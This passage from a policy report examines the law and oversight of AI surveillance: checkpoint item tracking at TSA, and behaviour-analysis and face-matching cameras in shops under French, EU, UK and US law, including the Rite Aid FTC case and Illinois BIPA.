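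It is unclear whether a checkpoint tracker would count as high-impact. OMB presumes that law enforcement and biometric uses are, but officials can decide that a particular one is not. In January 2026 DHS classed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS usually justified the 46 by saying that the software only supports a decision. TSA could say the same of a tracker, because an officer looks at each flag and decides what to do. The agency would then not have to test the system or offer an appeal, because of the same human check that is supposed to protect passengers.

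The United States described TSA's Answer Engine to ICAO as a chatbot that helps frontline staff look up procedures and regulations. In July 2026 DHS moved it into the high-impact class without giving a reason. If a chatbot that looks up rules is high-impact, software that alerts an officer that a passenger has taken somebody else's bag should be too. The change did not bring an appeal process, though, because DHS marked that requirement as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit organisation, told FedScoop that use of the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

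AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 reports from across the government, of which only 16 have an established way to appeal. Agencies left the question blank for 317 of the 445, so the public can't tell from the list whether those systems have one.

### Looking for tracking in the public list

DHS publishes an inventory of its AI uses, which should in principle include a checkpoint tracker, even one still in development or at the pilot stage. An archived copy of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives a total of 19 uses for TSA. FedScoop's two articles on the 2026 versions do not mention item tracking or video analytics at checkpoints, but they discuss only two TSA tools, both of which answer or sort questions, so they do not show whether DHS lists a tracker or how it would classify one.

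Even the full list may omit some systems used at checkpoints. DHS says it covers only "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, which could exclude much of what happens at a checkpoint. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify some uses of off-the-shelf products together, without listing each one, unless they are high-impact. A federal list would not include an airport's own system. The American paper for ICAO mentions video analytics for suspicious behaviour but names no system, so nobody can match that claim to an entry.

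### What happened with face matching

Face matching at the ID desk is the closest precedent, because TSA also expanded it in stages, promised to delete the pictures and made it optional. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, spent years examining it. Its staff published their report in May 2025 without a board vote. President Trump had dismissed the three Democratic members in January, leaving the board with one member, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

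The PCLOB staff recommended that face matching stay voluntary. According to The Record, they also asked TSA to justify the benefit of the cameras more clearly and to make accuracy more consistent between demographic groups. They found that DHS's chief privacy officer had not carried out a privacy compliance review required by a departmental directive, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). It was unclear whether the directive was still in force. This is the most worrying finding for item tracking, which would depend on the same internal checks. Biometric Update could not establish whether TSA's leaders had accepted the report, which is not binding.

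In September 2026 the DHS inspector general published a summary of an audit whose detailed findings are classified. Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, report that the audit found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data. Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*, reports that a supplier could extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge. *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-matching software, is more reassuring about the checkpoints themselves. It reports that TSA deleted routine photos promptly, but that during repairs a contractor could copy images and TSA could not confirm that the copies were gone.

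If CaraComp is right, TSA kept its promise about deletion, but the pictures were still at risk. A rule that temporary identifiers expire at the exit would have the same weakness if a technician could copy the log during a repair. The public cannot check the favourable part of the audit because the supporting details are classified, as Bureaucracy Times complains in *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026). A separate audit found weak access controls at TSA that could let an attacker compromise networks and reach sensitive information, according to Wilkinson's *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* (2026).

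Congress has not acted on these issues. Senators from both parties first introduced the Traveler Privacy Protection Act in 2023 and reintroduced it in May 2025. The bill would restrict face matching at checkpoints, chiefly by protecting passengers' right to refuse it and limiting how long TSA keeps their pictures. It was still in committee in late September 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. Even if it passed, it would probably not cover a system that follows passengers by position and clothing.

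In September 2026 Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a broader bill that would ban federal use of biometric surveillance (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Agencies could use such systems only with explicit permission from Congress (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). Depending on its definitions, the bill could cover software that recognises people by their body shape or walk, but it would probably not cover a tracker that uses only their positions.

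### Opting out of a camera on the ceiling

A passenger who refuses face matching at the ID desk can ask an officer to compare the card with their face instead. The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* reports that the PCLOB staff found TSA did not make this option clear. *Comply to Fly?* (2025), by the campaign group the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), collected travellers' own accounts. According to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment* (2025), it drew on hundreds of people at 91 airports and called for a halt to the programme and a dedicated complaints procedure. The group had told travellers about their right to opt out and invited them to report back, so its sample cannot show how common bad experiences are. TSA is also adding biometric e-gates (Liang, 2026, *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*), and travellers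 who decline at a gate will need an officer nearby to check their card.

Passengers have no such moment of choice with ceiling cameras, which film everyone in the lane. The software has to detect a person before it can leave them out of tracking. Leaving someone out would also cause errors for others. If the software ignored Ana because she had opted out, it could assign her rucksack to Ben, the nearest passenger it was tracking, and raise an alarm when she collected it.

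TSA could instead keep some lanes free of tracking. This would work only if those lanes were about as fast as the others and choosing one did not look suspicious. Or TSA could let passengers opt out of storage. The software would still track them to the exit, but would then delete their track and footage early. This option is easier to run, but the software could still flag those passengers. At a small airport with a single lane, it might be the only choice TSA could offer.

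### Europe starts from a different place

European data protection law requires an airport to have a legal basis before it records people at all, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has applied that law to face matching at airports. The French regulator had asked it about systems that use passengers' faces to speed them through bag drop, security and boarding. In an opinion of May 2024 the board compared four designs, mainly by where the face data would be and who could unlock it:

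| Where the face data is kept | Who can unlock it | The board's view |
|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's own device | The passenger | Can be lawful |
| In a database at the airport | The passenger, who holds the key | Can be lawful |
| In a database at the airport | The airport | Unlawful |
| In a cloud run for the airline | The airline or its supplier | Unlawful |

The board reasoned that a breach of a central database could expose very many people, and that airports could get passengers through by less intrusive means. It also wrote that airports should process only the faces of passengers who have actively enrolled and agreed. The opinion led the Italian regulator to halt face boarding in September 2025 at Milan's Linate airport, where the operator stored the data centrally.

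The opinion covers face matching to improve passenger flow, so it does not decide whether item tracking is lawful. A tracker that uses only positions probably doesn't process biometric data as EU law defines it. Its records would still be personal data, because the airport could single out a passenger and often find their name. If the tracker recognised people by their body shape or the way they walk, the stricter rules on biometric data could apply.

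An airport would also need a valid legal basis for tracking passengers. EU aviation security rules require it to screen passengers and cabin bags for prohibited articles. They also link hold luggage to passengers, by restricting airlines from carrying bags whose owner is not on board, but they do not seem to require anyone to record who owns which cabin bag. The airport would therefore have to rely on a public task or on its own legitimate interests, and in either case show that tracking is necessary. Passengers could object, which would raise the same practical problem as opting out in the United States. The airport would also have to assess the risks before it started, because it would be monitoring a public place systematically and on a large scale.

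No European court or regulator seems to have ruled on item tracking at a checkpoint. A regulator would probably ask why the airport could not use a less intrusive measure, such as holding back the trays.

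## May shops in the European Union and the United Kingdom analyse customers' behaviour?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which a European airport would also have to satisfy, already applies to gesture software in shops. The United Kingdom kept a very similar version when it left the EU. Neither version mentions shoplifting cameras, so whether a shop may use them depends on whether the software handles personal data, whether that data is biometric, what legal basis the shop has, whether the analysis is necessary and proportionate, and whether customers can object. The French regulator has concluded that the software is unlawful without a specific law, but thousands of French shops use it.

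### Personal data, but probably not biometric data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. A clip of a customer at a shelf meets that definition even if nobody in the shop knows the customer's name, because staff can distinguish the customer from other people. A system that analyses the clip for a second and then deletes it has still processed personal data. Converting the customer's image to a skeleton of points changes little if the shop also keeps the video.

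The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly, as data from technical processing of physical or behavioural features that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. Gesture software measures behaviour but does not try to identify the person. In a reply to a public consultation, Veesion (2022) wrote that its software uses no face recognition, records no identities and cannot follow a particular customer, even one who has stolen something. If that is true, its chief executive, Thibault David, is probably right that the software performs no biometric analysis in the GDPR's sense.

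A shop that analyses customers' behaviour without using biometric data to identify them avoids the strictest rules. The GDPR forbids organisations to process biometric data to identify people, with a few exceptions, which is a serious obstacle to face matching in EU shops. According to a leaflet from the French data protection authority, the CNIL (2023), face recognition generally needs a law or decree and always needs an impact assessment. In 2021 the Spanish regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for a live face recognition system meant to recognise people whom courts had banned from its shops.

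The CNIL bases its objection on the ordinary rules, which gesture software still has to meet, so David's reply is probably correct but mostly irrelevant.

### What legal basis does a shop have?

Anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal bases. Consent doesn't work here, because it has to be a free and specific choice made by a clear act. Nacera Bekhat, who heads the CNIL's work on the digital economy and financial sector, points out in an interview for Baqué's *Walking through a store aisle does not mean I have consented* (2025) that customers do not give consent by walking in.

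That leaves legitimate interests, the legal basis on which most shops run ordinary CCTV. The shop must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that customers' interests and rights do not outweigh that aim. Nobody disputes that preventing theft is a lawful aim, but the other two conditions are disputed.

France's internal security code also regulates cameras in shops. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Midy, 2026), it allows them in premises that are particularly exposed to assault or theft. The shop needs authorisation from the prefect, who represents the state in each département. Each authorisation lasts up to five years, and the shop may keep recordings for at most a month. The code sets no conditions for software that analyses the pictures.

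Veesion takes that silence to mean that it may operate, since it sees its product as an aid to cameras that the shop already has. The CNIL disagreed in a position published in July 2022. It considers that analysis software changes the nature of a camera, so permission to film does not include permission to analyse. In its view, cameras covered by the code need a specific legal text before anyone adds such software. During the consultation, Veesion asked the CNIL to write that the software changes the "uses" of cameras instead of their "nature and scope". The difference matters because the old authorisation might be enough if the software only helps a guard do the same job.

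The CNIL has the stronger case, because a shopkeeper with a screen beside the till sees only a few moments of a few customers' visits, while the software examines every movement of every customer in view.

### Is it necessary and proportionate?

The CNIL has decided a related question about cameras in tobacco shops. French law requires tobacconists to check that customers are adults, and some installed cameras that scan faces to estimate age. In July 2025 the CNIL found these cameras unnecessary and disproportionate, according to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025). An estimate does not prove a customer's age, so a cashier who wants to be sure must still see a document. ActuIA's *The CNIL opposes the use of smart cameras to estimate customers' age* also reports a broader concern that such cameras get people used to constant surveillance in everyday places.

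Shops have a stronger argument that they need gesture software, because no document shows whether a customer intends to pay. But they would have to compare it with less intrusive measures such as security tags, and there seems to be no independent test of the software to base this on. The software also intrudes on many innocent customers. In the earlier example of a shop with 1,000 visits and 10 thefts, it analyses 990 innocent visits to find 7 thieves. A shop that loses a lot to theft and has already tried tags and a better layout could still make a reasonable case, but one that only wants to save the cost of a guard would find it harder. No European court seems to have ruled on either situation.

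### An objection that the camera cannot honour

A person may object to processing based on legitimate interests, for reasons related to their situation. The organisation must then stop using that person's data unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. A catalogue company can comply by deleting an address, but a shop camera starts to analyse customers as soon as they come into view. The customer would have to object at the door, and the software would have to exclude only that customer.

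To exempt one customer from analysis, the software has to distinguish her from the others. If a woman with a tremor objected because the system kept flagging her, exempting her in every aisle would require it to recognise her face or clothes on each camera, or to follow her with a temporary identifier. Veesion promises to do neither, which keeps its software outside the strictest rules but also prevents it from honouring a single customer's objection.

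Without tracking, the shop can let one customer opt out only by switching the analysis off for everyone. Veesion proposed much the same in 2022, with either a QR code that would let customers disable a camera anonymously or a button at the entrance. In a busy supermarket somebody would probably press the button every few minutes, and thieves would have the most reason to do so.

The CNIL wrote in its draft that practical ways of objecting too often put a heavy or even unrealistic burden on people, and that an objection can contradict the purpose of the analysis when a shop is looking for suspicious behaviour. Veesion complained, fairly, that companies were left having to offer a right that was both unrealistic and contrary to that purpose. The CNIL's answer is that Parliament has to resolve the problem, because Article 23 of the GDPR allows a law to restrict people's rights if the restriction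 is necessary and proportionate. Bekhat repeated this in October 2025, when she said that a law would need strong safeguards and would have to exclude the right to object.

Veesion's better legal argument is that the right to object is not absolute. It gives the example of a company that films its entrance and refuses a visitor's objection because it needs the pictures for an internal investigation already under way. But that company can point to a particular incident, whereas a shop that analyses everyone before anything has happened would have to refuse every objection for the same general reason, which would make the right meaningless.

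CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) exempts purely statistical uses, where nobody acts on the result, from the general ban, so a shop may be able to count its visitors by camera. CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) also covers this exception.

Cameras at self-checkouts may also be easier to defend. Bekhat was speaking of systems that cover all or almost all of a shop. A customer who objects to a camera over one till can go to a cashier, if the shop still has one.

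### Court rulings, and shops that carry on

Veesion has already lost once before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net says in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that a decision of 21 June 2024 declared this kind of software illegal. This may be a little too strong, because the decision seems to have come in urgent proceedings, where a judge decides whether to suspend a measure and does not settle the whole dispute.

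A ruling on the city of Nice carries more weight. Nice ran software on the cameras at its school entrances, and in May 2025 the CNIL adopted a formal opinion on how the city could use it. The city asked the Conseil d'État to quash that opinion, and two of the court's chambers heard the case together (*Decision of 30 January 2026*, 2026). According to the court's press release, *Nice*, the internal security code does not authorise algorithms that systematically and automatically analyse camera images.

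The ruling concerned cameras in Nice's public streets, so it does not directly decide what a pharmacy may do. But the same code covers shops' cameras, and it does not mention analysis software there either. A shopkeeper would need to explain why this omission prohibits the software in the street but allows it in a shop. Midy offers one possible reason, that people can choose not to enter a shop.

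Sales have continued despite this. Midy, who wants to legalise the software, concedes that its use is "not completely authorised". Veesion itself has never received a sanction, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Censorship and surveillance*.

One likely reason is that the GDPR puts most of the responsibility on whoever decides why and how to use the data, here normally the shop. The CNIL might have had to pursue thousands of pharmacists and grocers one by one to enforce its view, while a proposal to legalise what they were doing was before Parliament. A shopkeeper who sees a neighbour use the software for years without trouble may reasonably conclude that the risk is small.

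Farrant notes that no specific rule requires shops to announce behaviour detection, but the GDPR's general duty to inform people still applies, so a shop that hides the software also breaks the law on that ground. La Quadrature du Net has published photographs of notices that announce the software, and urges customers who see one to object to the manager and complain to the CNIL.

### A bill for a trial in shops

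Midy, who belongs to the centrist party Ensemble pour la République, proposed a short bill that would have permanently allowed shops to analyse their footage, live and afterwards. In January 2026 the Assembly's law committee rewrote it as a trial, with safeguards copied from the law on the 2024 Olympics. The committee's trial would have lasted until the end of 2031, but the version the Assembly passed on 16 February 2026 and sent to the Senate would end it on 31 December 2027.

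Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse* (2026), shops' analysis software could look only for theft, only in real time, and only for events that the government lists in a decree. It could not use biometric data, and nobody could connect it to other personal data, which would rule out links to a watchlist or a loyalty account. It could only alert staff, and no decision about a customer could rest on the alert alone.

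Before a shop could use the software, the CNIL would give its opinion on the decree, an official body would certify that the software meets a list of technical requirements, and the shop would submit an impact assessment. If the use was proportionate, the prefect could then authorise the shop in a published decision with reasons. Shops would have to tell customers beforehand and keep a register of what they did about each alert.

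That register could become the first sizeable public record of how often such alerts are right, but it would not show how many thefts the software missed. The bill also bans suppliers from training software on the footage. This would make the daily retraining that Yao and colleagues recommend illegal, though that retraining may be what keeps a detector accurate.

The adopted text never mentions the right to object, although that right is the main reason why the CNIL wants a law. Midy's original draft would have let the authorities limit it. Midy told the committee that a right to object would hardly work in practice and proposed informing customers before they enter instead. But the adopted text places the software under the GDPR without setting the right aside. Unless the government does so in the decree, shops would still have the problem they have today.

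### The arguments in Parliament

Supporters mostly make financial arguments. Midy says theft can cost shops up to 4% of sales, while their average margin is 2%. This compares the worst case with an average, so it does not show that a typical shop loses twice its profit. Midy also says the software cuts theft by 20 to 50%, but no published trial with comparison shops supports that range. A simpler and stronger argument is that many small shopkeepers already have cameras and a screen but cannot watch the screen while they serve customers. According to Midy, the shopkeeper responds to most alerts only by making sure that the customer pays.

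Official statistics do little to support either side. Members of the Assembly cited about 42,000 recorded shoplifting offences in a year, while Veesion puts the yearly cost of shoplifting at €5 billion. If both numbers were right and complete, the average theft would be worth about €119,000. Either shops report almost none of their losses, or the estimate includes much more than shoplifting.

Jean-François Coulomme, of the left-wing France Insoumise, told the committee that the software is a black box, because suppliers do not publish its code or training data, and that it would lead to more checks on poor people and ethnic minorities. He also said it would put shopkeepers at greater risk by sending them to confront suspects. The Socialist Hervé Saulignac objected that the bill's real purpose was to legalise products that shops were already using irregularly. In the Assemblée nationale's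 *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), Élisa Martin criticised the bill's phrase "automatic analysis of images" for making algorithmic surveillance sound harmless.

The constitutional case for the shop bill may depend on Midy's argument about choice. When the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews laws before they take effect, approved the Olympic trial in 2023, it gave weight to several safeguards, including that the law reserved the software for events with particular risks of serious disorder and excluded its use against risks to property. The shop bill's only purpose is to protect property. Midy narrowed it to theft because protecting people as well raised too many complications, so it no longer covers the one purpose that the Conseil had already accepted.

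Supporters could reply that people can avoid a particular shop but not the street. This argument is stronger in a town with five supermarkets than in a village with one, and it weakens as more shops install the software, which the bill would encourage.

### Amendment 844 and the RIPOST law

The Senate had not passed the shop bill by the summer, so its supporters turned to RIPOST, a broad public-order bill that the government was taking through Parliament. RIPOST covered subjects including illegal raves, fireworks and the misuse of laughing gas. Midy, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 844*, copied the shop bill into it almost word for word. The Assembly adopted the amendment in July, and it became Article 19 bis.

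The article was dropped when a joint committee of both chambers met on 20 July 2026 to agree on a final text. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Caure, Albertini and colleagues, 2026) contains the minutes. Isabelle Florennes, who presented the text for the Senate, thanked the members of the Assembly for accepting the deletion of the article, which she considered risky for privacy. Vincent Caure, who presented it for the Assembly, said he still personally supported the article.

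Sacha Houlié objected even though he had supported the Olympic trial. He told the committee that the official evaluation had shown that the software made errors and depended on an unusually large police presence. The amendment's sponsors had described the shop trial as a continuation of the "success" of the Olympic one, whose benefit the evaluators had called "limited and real".

The shop provision was removed from the RIPOST law before the Conseil constitutionnel upheld almost all of it, so the Conseil has never ruled on gesture software in shops. The law extended the wider trial of camera software to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net. Article 50 also lets the authorities use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, for up to three months at a time, with no limit on renewals. A minister will decide which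 kinds of place qualify. Even if shopping centres did, the purpose would be to prevent attacks, so a shop could not rely on this article to look for theft.

The position in French shops in December 2026 is therefore as follows:

| Use | Position |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CCTV that staff watch | Lawful if the prefect has authorised it |
| Software that only produces statistics, such as visitor numbers | Can be lawful |
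| Gesture software that alerts staff | Unlawful without a specific law, according to the CNIL |
| Face matching against a watchlist | Generally needs a law or decree |
| Police software that analyses recordings in a criminal investigation | Lawful under criminal procedure rules |

The February bill can still proceed in the Senate, but little time is left for the trial it describes. The evaluation is due by 30 September 2027, less than ten months away, and the trial could not start until the decree, the certificates and the prefects' decisions were in place. A trial that began next summer would give the evaluators only a few weeks of data.

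In a separate Senate bill, *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique*, Verzelen, Médevielle and colleagues (2026) propose to make camera analysis permanent, without a trial, and to allow training on the footage. Shopkeepers would gain little directly, because the alerts would go to the police, fire services and transport security staff. The senators also mention that existing cameras contain the technology but installers leave it switched off, which they offer as proof that the change would be cheap. It also means that an inspector could not tell from a shop's cameras whether the ban was being obeyed.

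### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in addition to the GDPR. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone. A shop that meets every duty in the AI Act can still break the GDPR, because being on the high-risk list does not make a use lawful.

The Act treats gesture software as emotion recognition if it infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data includes measurements of behaviour even if they identify nobody, so it covers some data that the GDPR's definition does not. "Intentions" could easily include the intention to steal. But the Act's introductory notes exclude the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or movements, unless the software uses them to infer an emotion or intention.

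A system that reports "a bottle went into a coat" therefore probably falls outside the high-risk list, while one that reports "this customer is nervous and may be about to steal" is probably emotion recognition, which is high-risk. The same distinction separates gesture software, which detects acts, from SPOT, which judges states of mind. Suppliers have a strong incentive to describe their products as detecting acts, and a score for "suspicious behaviour" could fit either description.

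| Use in a shop | Class under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Detecting that an item went into a bag or pocket | Probably not high-risk |
| Inferring customers' nervousness or intention to steal from their bodies | High-risk |
| Inferring employees' emotions at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Face matching against a watchlist, for the shop's own security | High-risk |
| Live face matching on behalf of the police | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

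The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, and customers are neither employees nor pupils. European Commission guidelines published in February 2025 conclude that the ban does not apply to a supermarket or bank that uses such software to detect a customer about to commit a robbery, provided that the system does not track employees and has enough safeguards. Shop assistants appear on the same cameras as customers, so a shop would need some way to exclude them and would face the same difficulty as with a customer who objects.

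The best-known ban covers live face matching for law enforcement, so it does not apply to a shop acting for itself, though it could apply to one that ran live matching on behalf of the police. Private face matching is still a high-risk use, which means staff may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That check might have spared someone like Sara, whom the software confused with another person. It would have helped Warren Rajah less, because staff at Sainsbury's threw him out although the software had matched somebody else.

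The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk duties of this kind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had taken a position by spring 2026, as DWF's *Newsletter Tech / Data* (2026) notes. The duties already apply unless the postponement became law before August 2026, in which case shops and suppliers have another year. The postponement does not affect the bans or the GDPR.

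### The British regulator's approach

Britain has no equivalent of the French rule that shops need a prefect's authorisation for cameras. Its regulator, the ICO, has never said that analysing customers requires a specific law, and it decides case by case. It has paid far more attention to face matching than to gesture software, probably because British shops use face matching much more.

In 2021 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published an opinion on live face matching in public places. None of the organisations whose systems it had finished investigating could fully justify them. In 2023 the ICO closed its investigation of Facewatch, accepting that the company had a legitimate purpose in helping to prevent crime. Facewatch had agreed, among other changes, to concentrate on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences, and to keep vulnerable people off its list.

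Later cases raise doubts about how well those promises work. One involved paracetamol worth less than £1, which is hard to call a significant offence. Another involved Byron Long, whose mental health was already fragile. Despite its earlier warning to Facewatch, the ICO does not seem to have announced that it has reopened the investigation.

The ICO can be strict when a less intrusive measure is obviously available. In 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record employees' working hours, because the company could have used ID cards instead. Shops can argue that ID cards would not help them catch thieves.

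The latest guidance sounds more encouraging to retailers. On 3 July 2026 the regulator published advice for small shops on sharing information about crime, with checklists and template documents. The introductory blog post, ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026), acknowledges a feeling among retailers that the law is not on their side, but says the law lets them use CCTV footage to protect their staff and premises. The post still describes a "high bar" for face matching in public places, because of the kind of data involved and the risk of identifying the wrong person, and it does not mention gesture software.

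The same post cites an estimate from the British Retail Consortium, the retailers' trade body, of almost 5.5 million thefts a year. That is roughly ten times the number police record in England and Wales, which helps explain why the ICO wants to appear helpful.

Suppliers of gesture software should take seriously the ICO's 2022 warning to organisations about "emotion analysis" technology, which includes software that interprets the way people walk or move their faces. The ICO said that the science was immature and the results could be discriminatory.

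### What the 2025 Act changed

Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it easier for British shops to justify monitoring. Before, a shop that relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis had to weigh its aim against its customers' rights. The Act removes this requirement for a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime.

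The shop still has to show that the processing is necessary, so it must consider whether tags and guards would be enough. But it no longer has to explain why preventing a few thefts outweighs the interests of the hundreds of honest customers the software analyses, which was probably the hardest part of the test for gesture software.

Face matching benefits much less because the Act kept the requirement for a separate justification when biometric data is used to identify people. The usual justification is that the use is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts and serves a substantial public interest.

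Customers can still object, and the shop can refuse if it has compelling grounds. British shops with gesture software therefore have the same technical problem as French ones, but the ICO does not seem to have drawn the same conclusion from it as the CNIL. A British court could reach its own view if an objecting customer sued.

The Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could let software alone make a decision with serious effects on someone in only a few situations. Now it generally may, as long as it tells the person, lets them put their case, and gives them a way to contest the decision and have a human review it. The old, stricter approach still applies to decisions that rely on sensitive data, including face matches.

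This will change little for most shops, because an employee decides whether to approach the customer. The test under the Act is whether the employee's involvement is "meaningful". An employee who watches the clip and can ignore the alert probably meets that test. A guard who removes whoever the phone shows may not. If a court agreed, a shop that bans people after a face match would be making an automated decision with sensitive data, which the law still restricts. A self-checkout gate that stays shut after a missed scan is even more automatic, but a one-minute delay is probably not serious enough for these rules to apply.

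Since June 2026, organisations have also had to give people a way to complain about the use of their data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. A customer whose calls and emails go unanswered, as Ian Clayton's did, can now cite that deadline, although the Act requires only that a full answer follow "without undue delay".

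## What have the United States, Australia and New Zealand decided about shops?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most American customers have nothing like the British right to complain to a shop about the use of their data. Congress has passed laws on particular kinds of data, such as medical records and credit reports, but none on shop cameras. *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ tech faces BIPA lawsuit* (2024), by Darrow, which finds cases for lawyers who sue companies, fairly contrasts this with the GDPR. American shops must therefore follow consumer-protection law and differing state and city rules. Australia and New Zealand do have general privacy laws, and the main dispute there has been whether a shop may scan everyone's face to find a few offenders.

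### What Rite Aid's cameras did

The FTC can act against unfair business practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practices' benefits do not outweigh. On 19 December 2023 the agency used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It also accused the company of breaking a 2010 order on data security, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023).

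From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face matching in hundreds of its shops. Two suppliers helped it build a watchlist of people it believed had committed or attempted crimes there, with their names and any criminal background it knew of. The list held tens of thousands of pictures, many of poor quality because they came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC says that staff who received false matches followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police and accused them of theft in front of friends or family. According to the complaint, they searched an 11-year-old girl.

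The system produced thousands of false matches. Some were obviously wrong because the software matched customers with people listed for incidents thousands of miles away. Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, wrote that a single picture had set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops within five days.

Rite Aid's shops were more likely to get false matches in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. According to the complaint, about 80% of all its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face matching were in other areas. Innocent customers in Black or Asian neighbourhoods were therefore more likely both to be scanned and to be wrongly matched.

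The FTC also said that Rite Aid had not asked either supplier how accurate the software was, tested it, kept poor pictures off the list, or counted the false matches. A later version let employees report a bad match and required them to do so, but the company did not check that they did. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* quotes the complaint's claim that staff were instructed not to tell customers or the media about the system.

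Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with them and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face matching for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and tell others who held them to do the same. If it later used any automated system that tracks or flags customers by their biometric data, it would have to display clear notices, tell people when it put them on a list or acted against them, and answer complaints in writing. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the company would need a monitoring programme to deal with the risks, and would have to stop using the system if it could not control them.

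Bedoya wanted other companies to treat these terms as a "baseline", according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023). But the order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in October 2025. It also gave customers no compensation, and they cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

### Could the FTC act over a gesture or a missed scan?

The unfairness test is not specific to faces. In a May 2023 policy statement, the FTC also counted characteristic movements and gestures, such as a person's way of walking, as biometric information. A shop that bought gesture software without testing it, did not count false flags and told staff nothing about errors would repeat most of Rite Aid's failures.

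Injury would be the harder part to prove. If staff search or throw out innocent customers because the system flagged them, the harm is the same as at Rite Aid. If a till asks someone to rescan a tin of tomatoes, the harm is slight, although the FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial. The shop could also argue that less theft means lower prices, or that customers who had read a clear notice could have gone elsewhere.

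Evidence would also be a problem. Rite Aid's errors were easy to spot because nobody can be in over 100 shops in one week. A clip of a hand going into a coat can't be checked this way, so someone would have to compare the clips with the till records. If a shop never did this, the FTC would have little proof of harm, though it could treat the shop's failure to count its errors as a failure in itself.

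The FTC does not seem to have brought another case against a shop over false flags, and in July 2026 KQED still used Rite Aid as its example of what can go wrong. The closest later cases, both from late 2024, concerned advertising. The FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they distinguish weapons from harmless items. It accused IntelliVision of claiming without enough evidence that its face-matching software was free of racial and gender bias. Both companies settled. The same approach could work against a supplier of gesture software that advertises a fall in theft it cannot back up, and the FTC would not have to find a wrongly accused customer.

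### Written consent in Illinois

Illinois lets customers sue under its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of the hand or face, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). It specifies a "scan of hand or face geometry" and excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as height and weight.

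Before collecting data, a company must tell people in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and get their written consent, which can be an electronic signature. There is no exception for catching thieves. This makes a live watchlist almost impossible to run lawfully, because the software has to scan a person's face to identify them, before the company can ask for consent.

Until 2024, damages could be very large because the Illinois Supreme Court had held in Cothron v. White Castle (2023) that each unlawful scan was a separate violation. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* gives the example of Reginald Clay, who says his employer, a railway, required about 1,500 fingerprint scans. At $5,000 each, he could have claimed $7.5 million.

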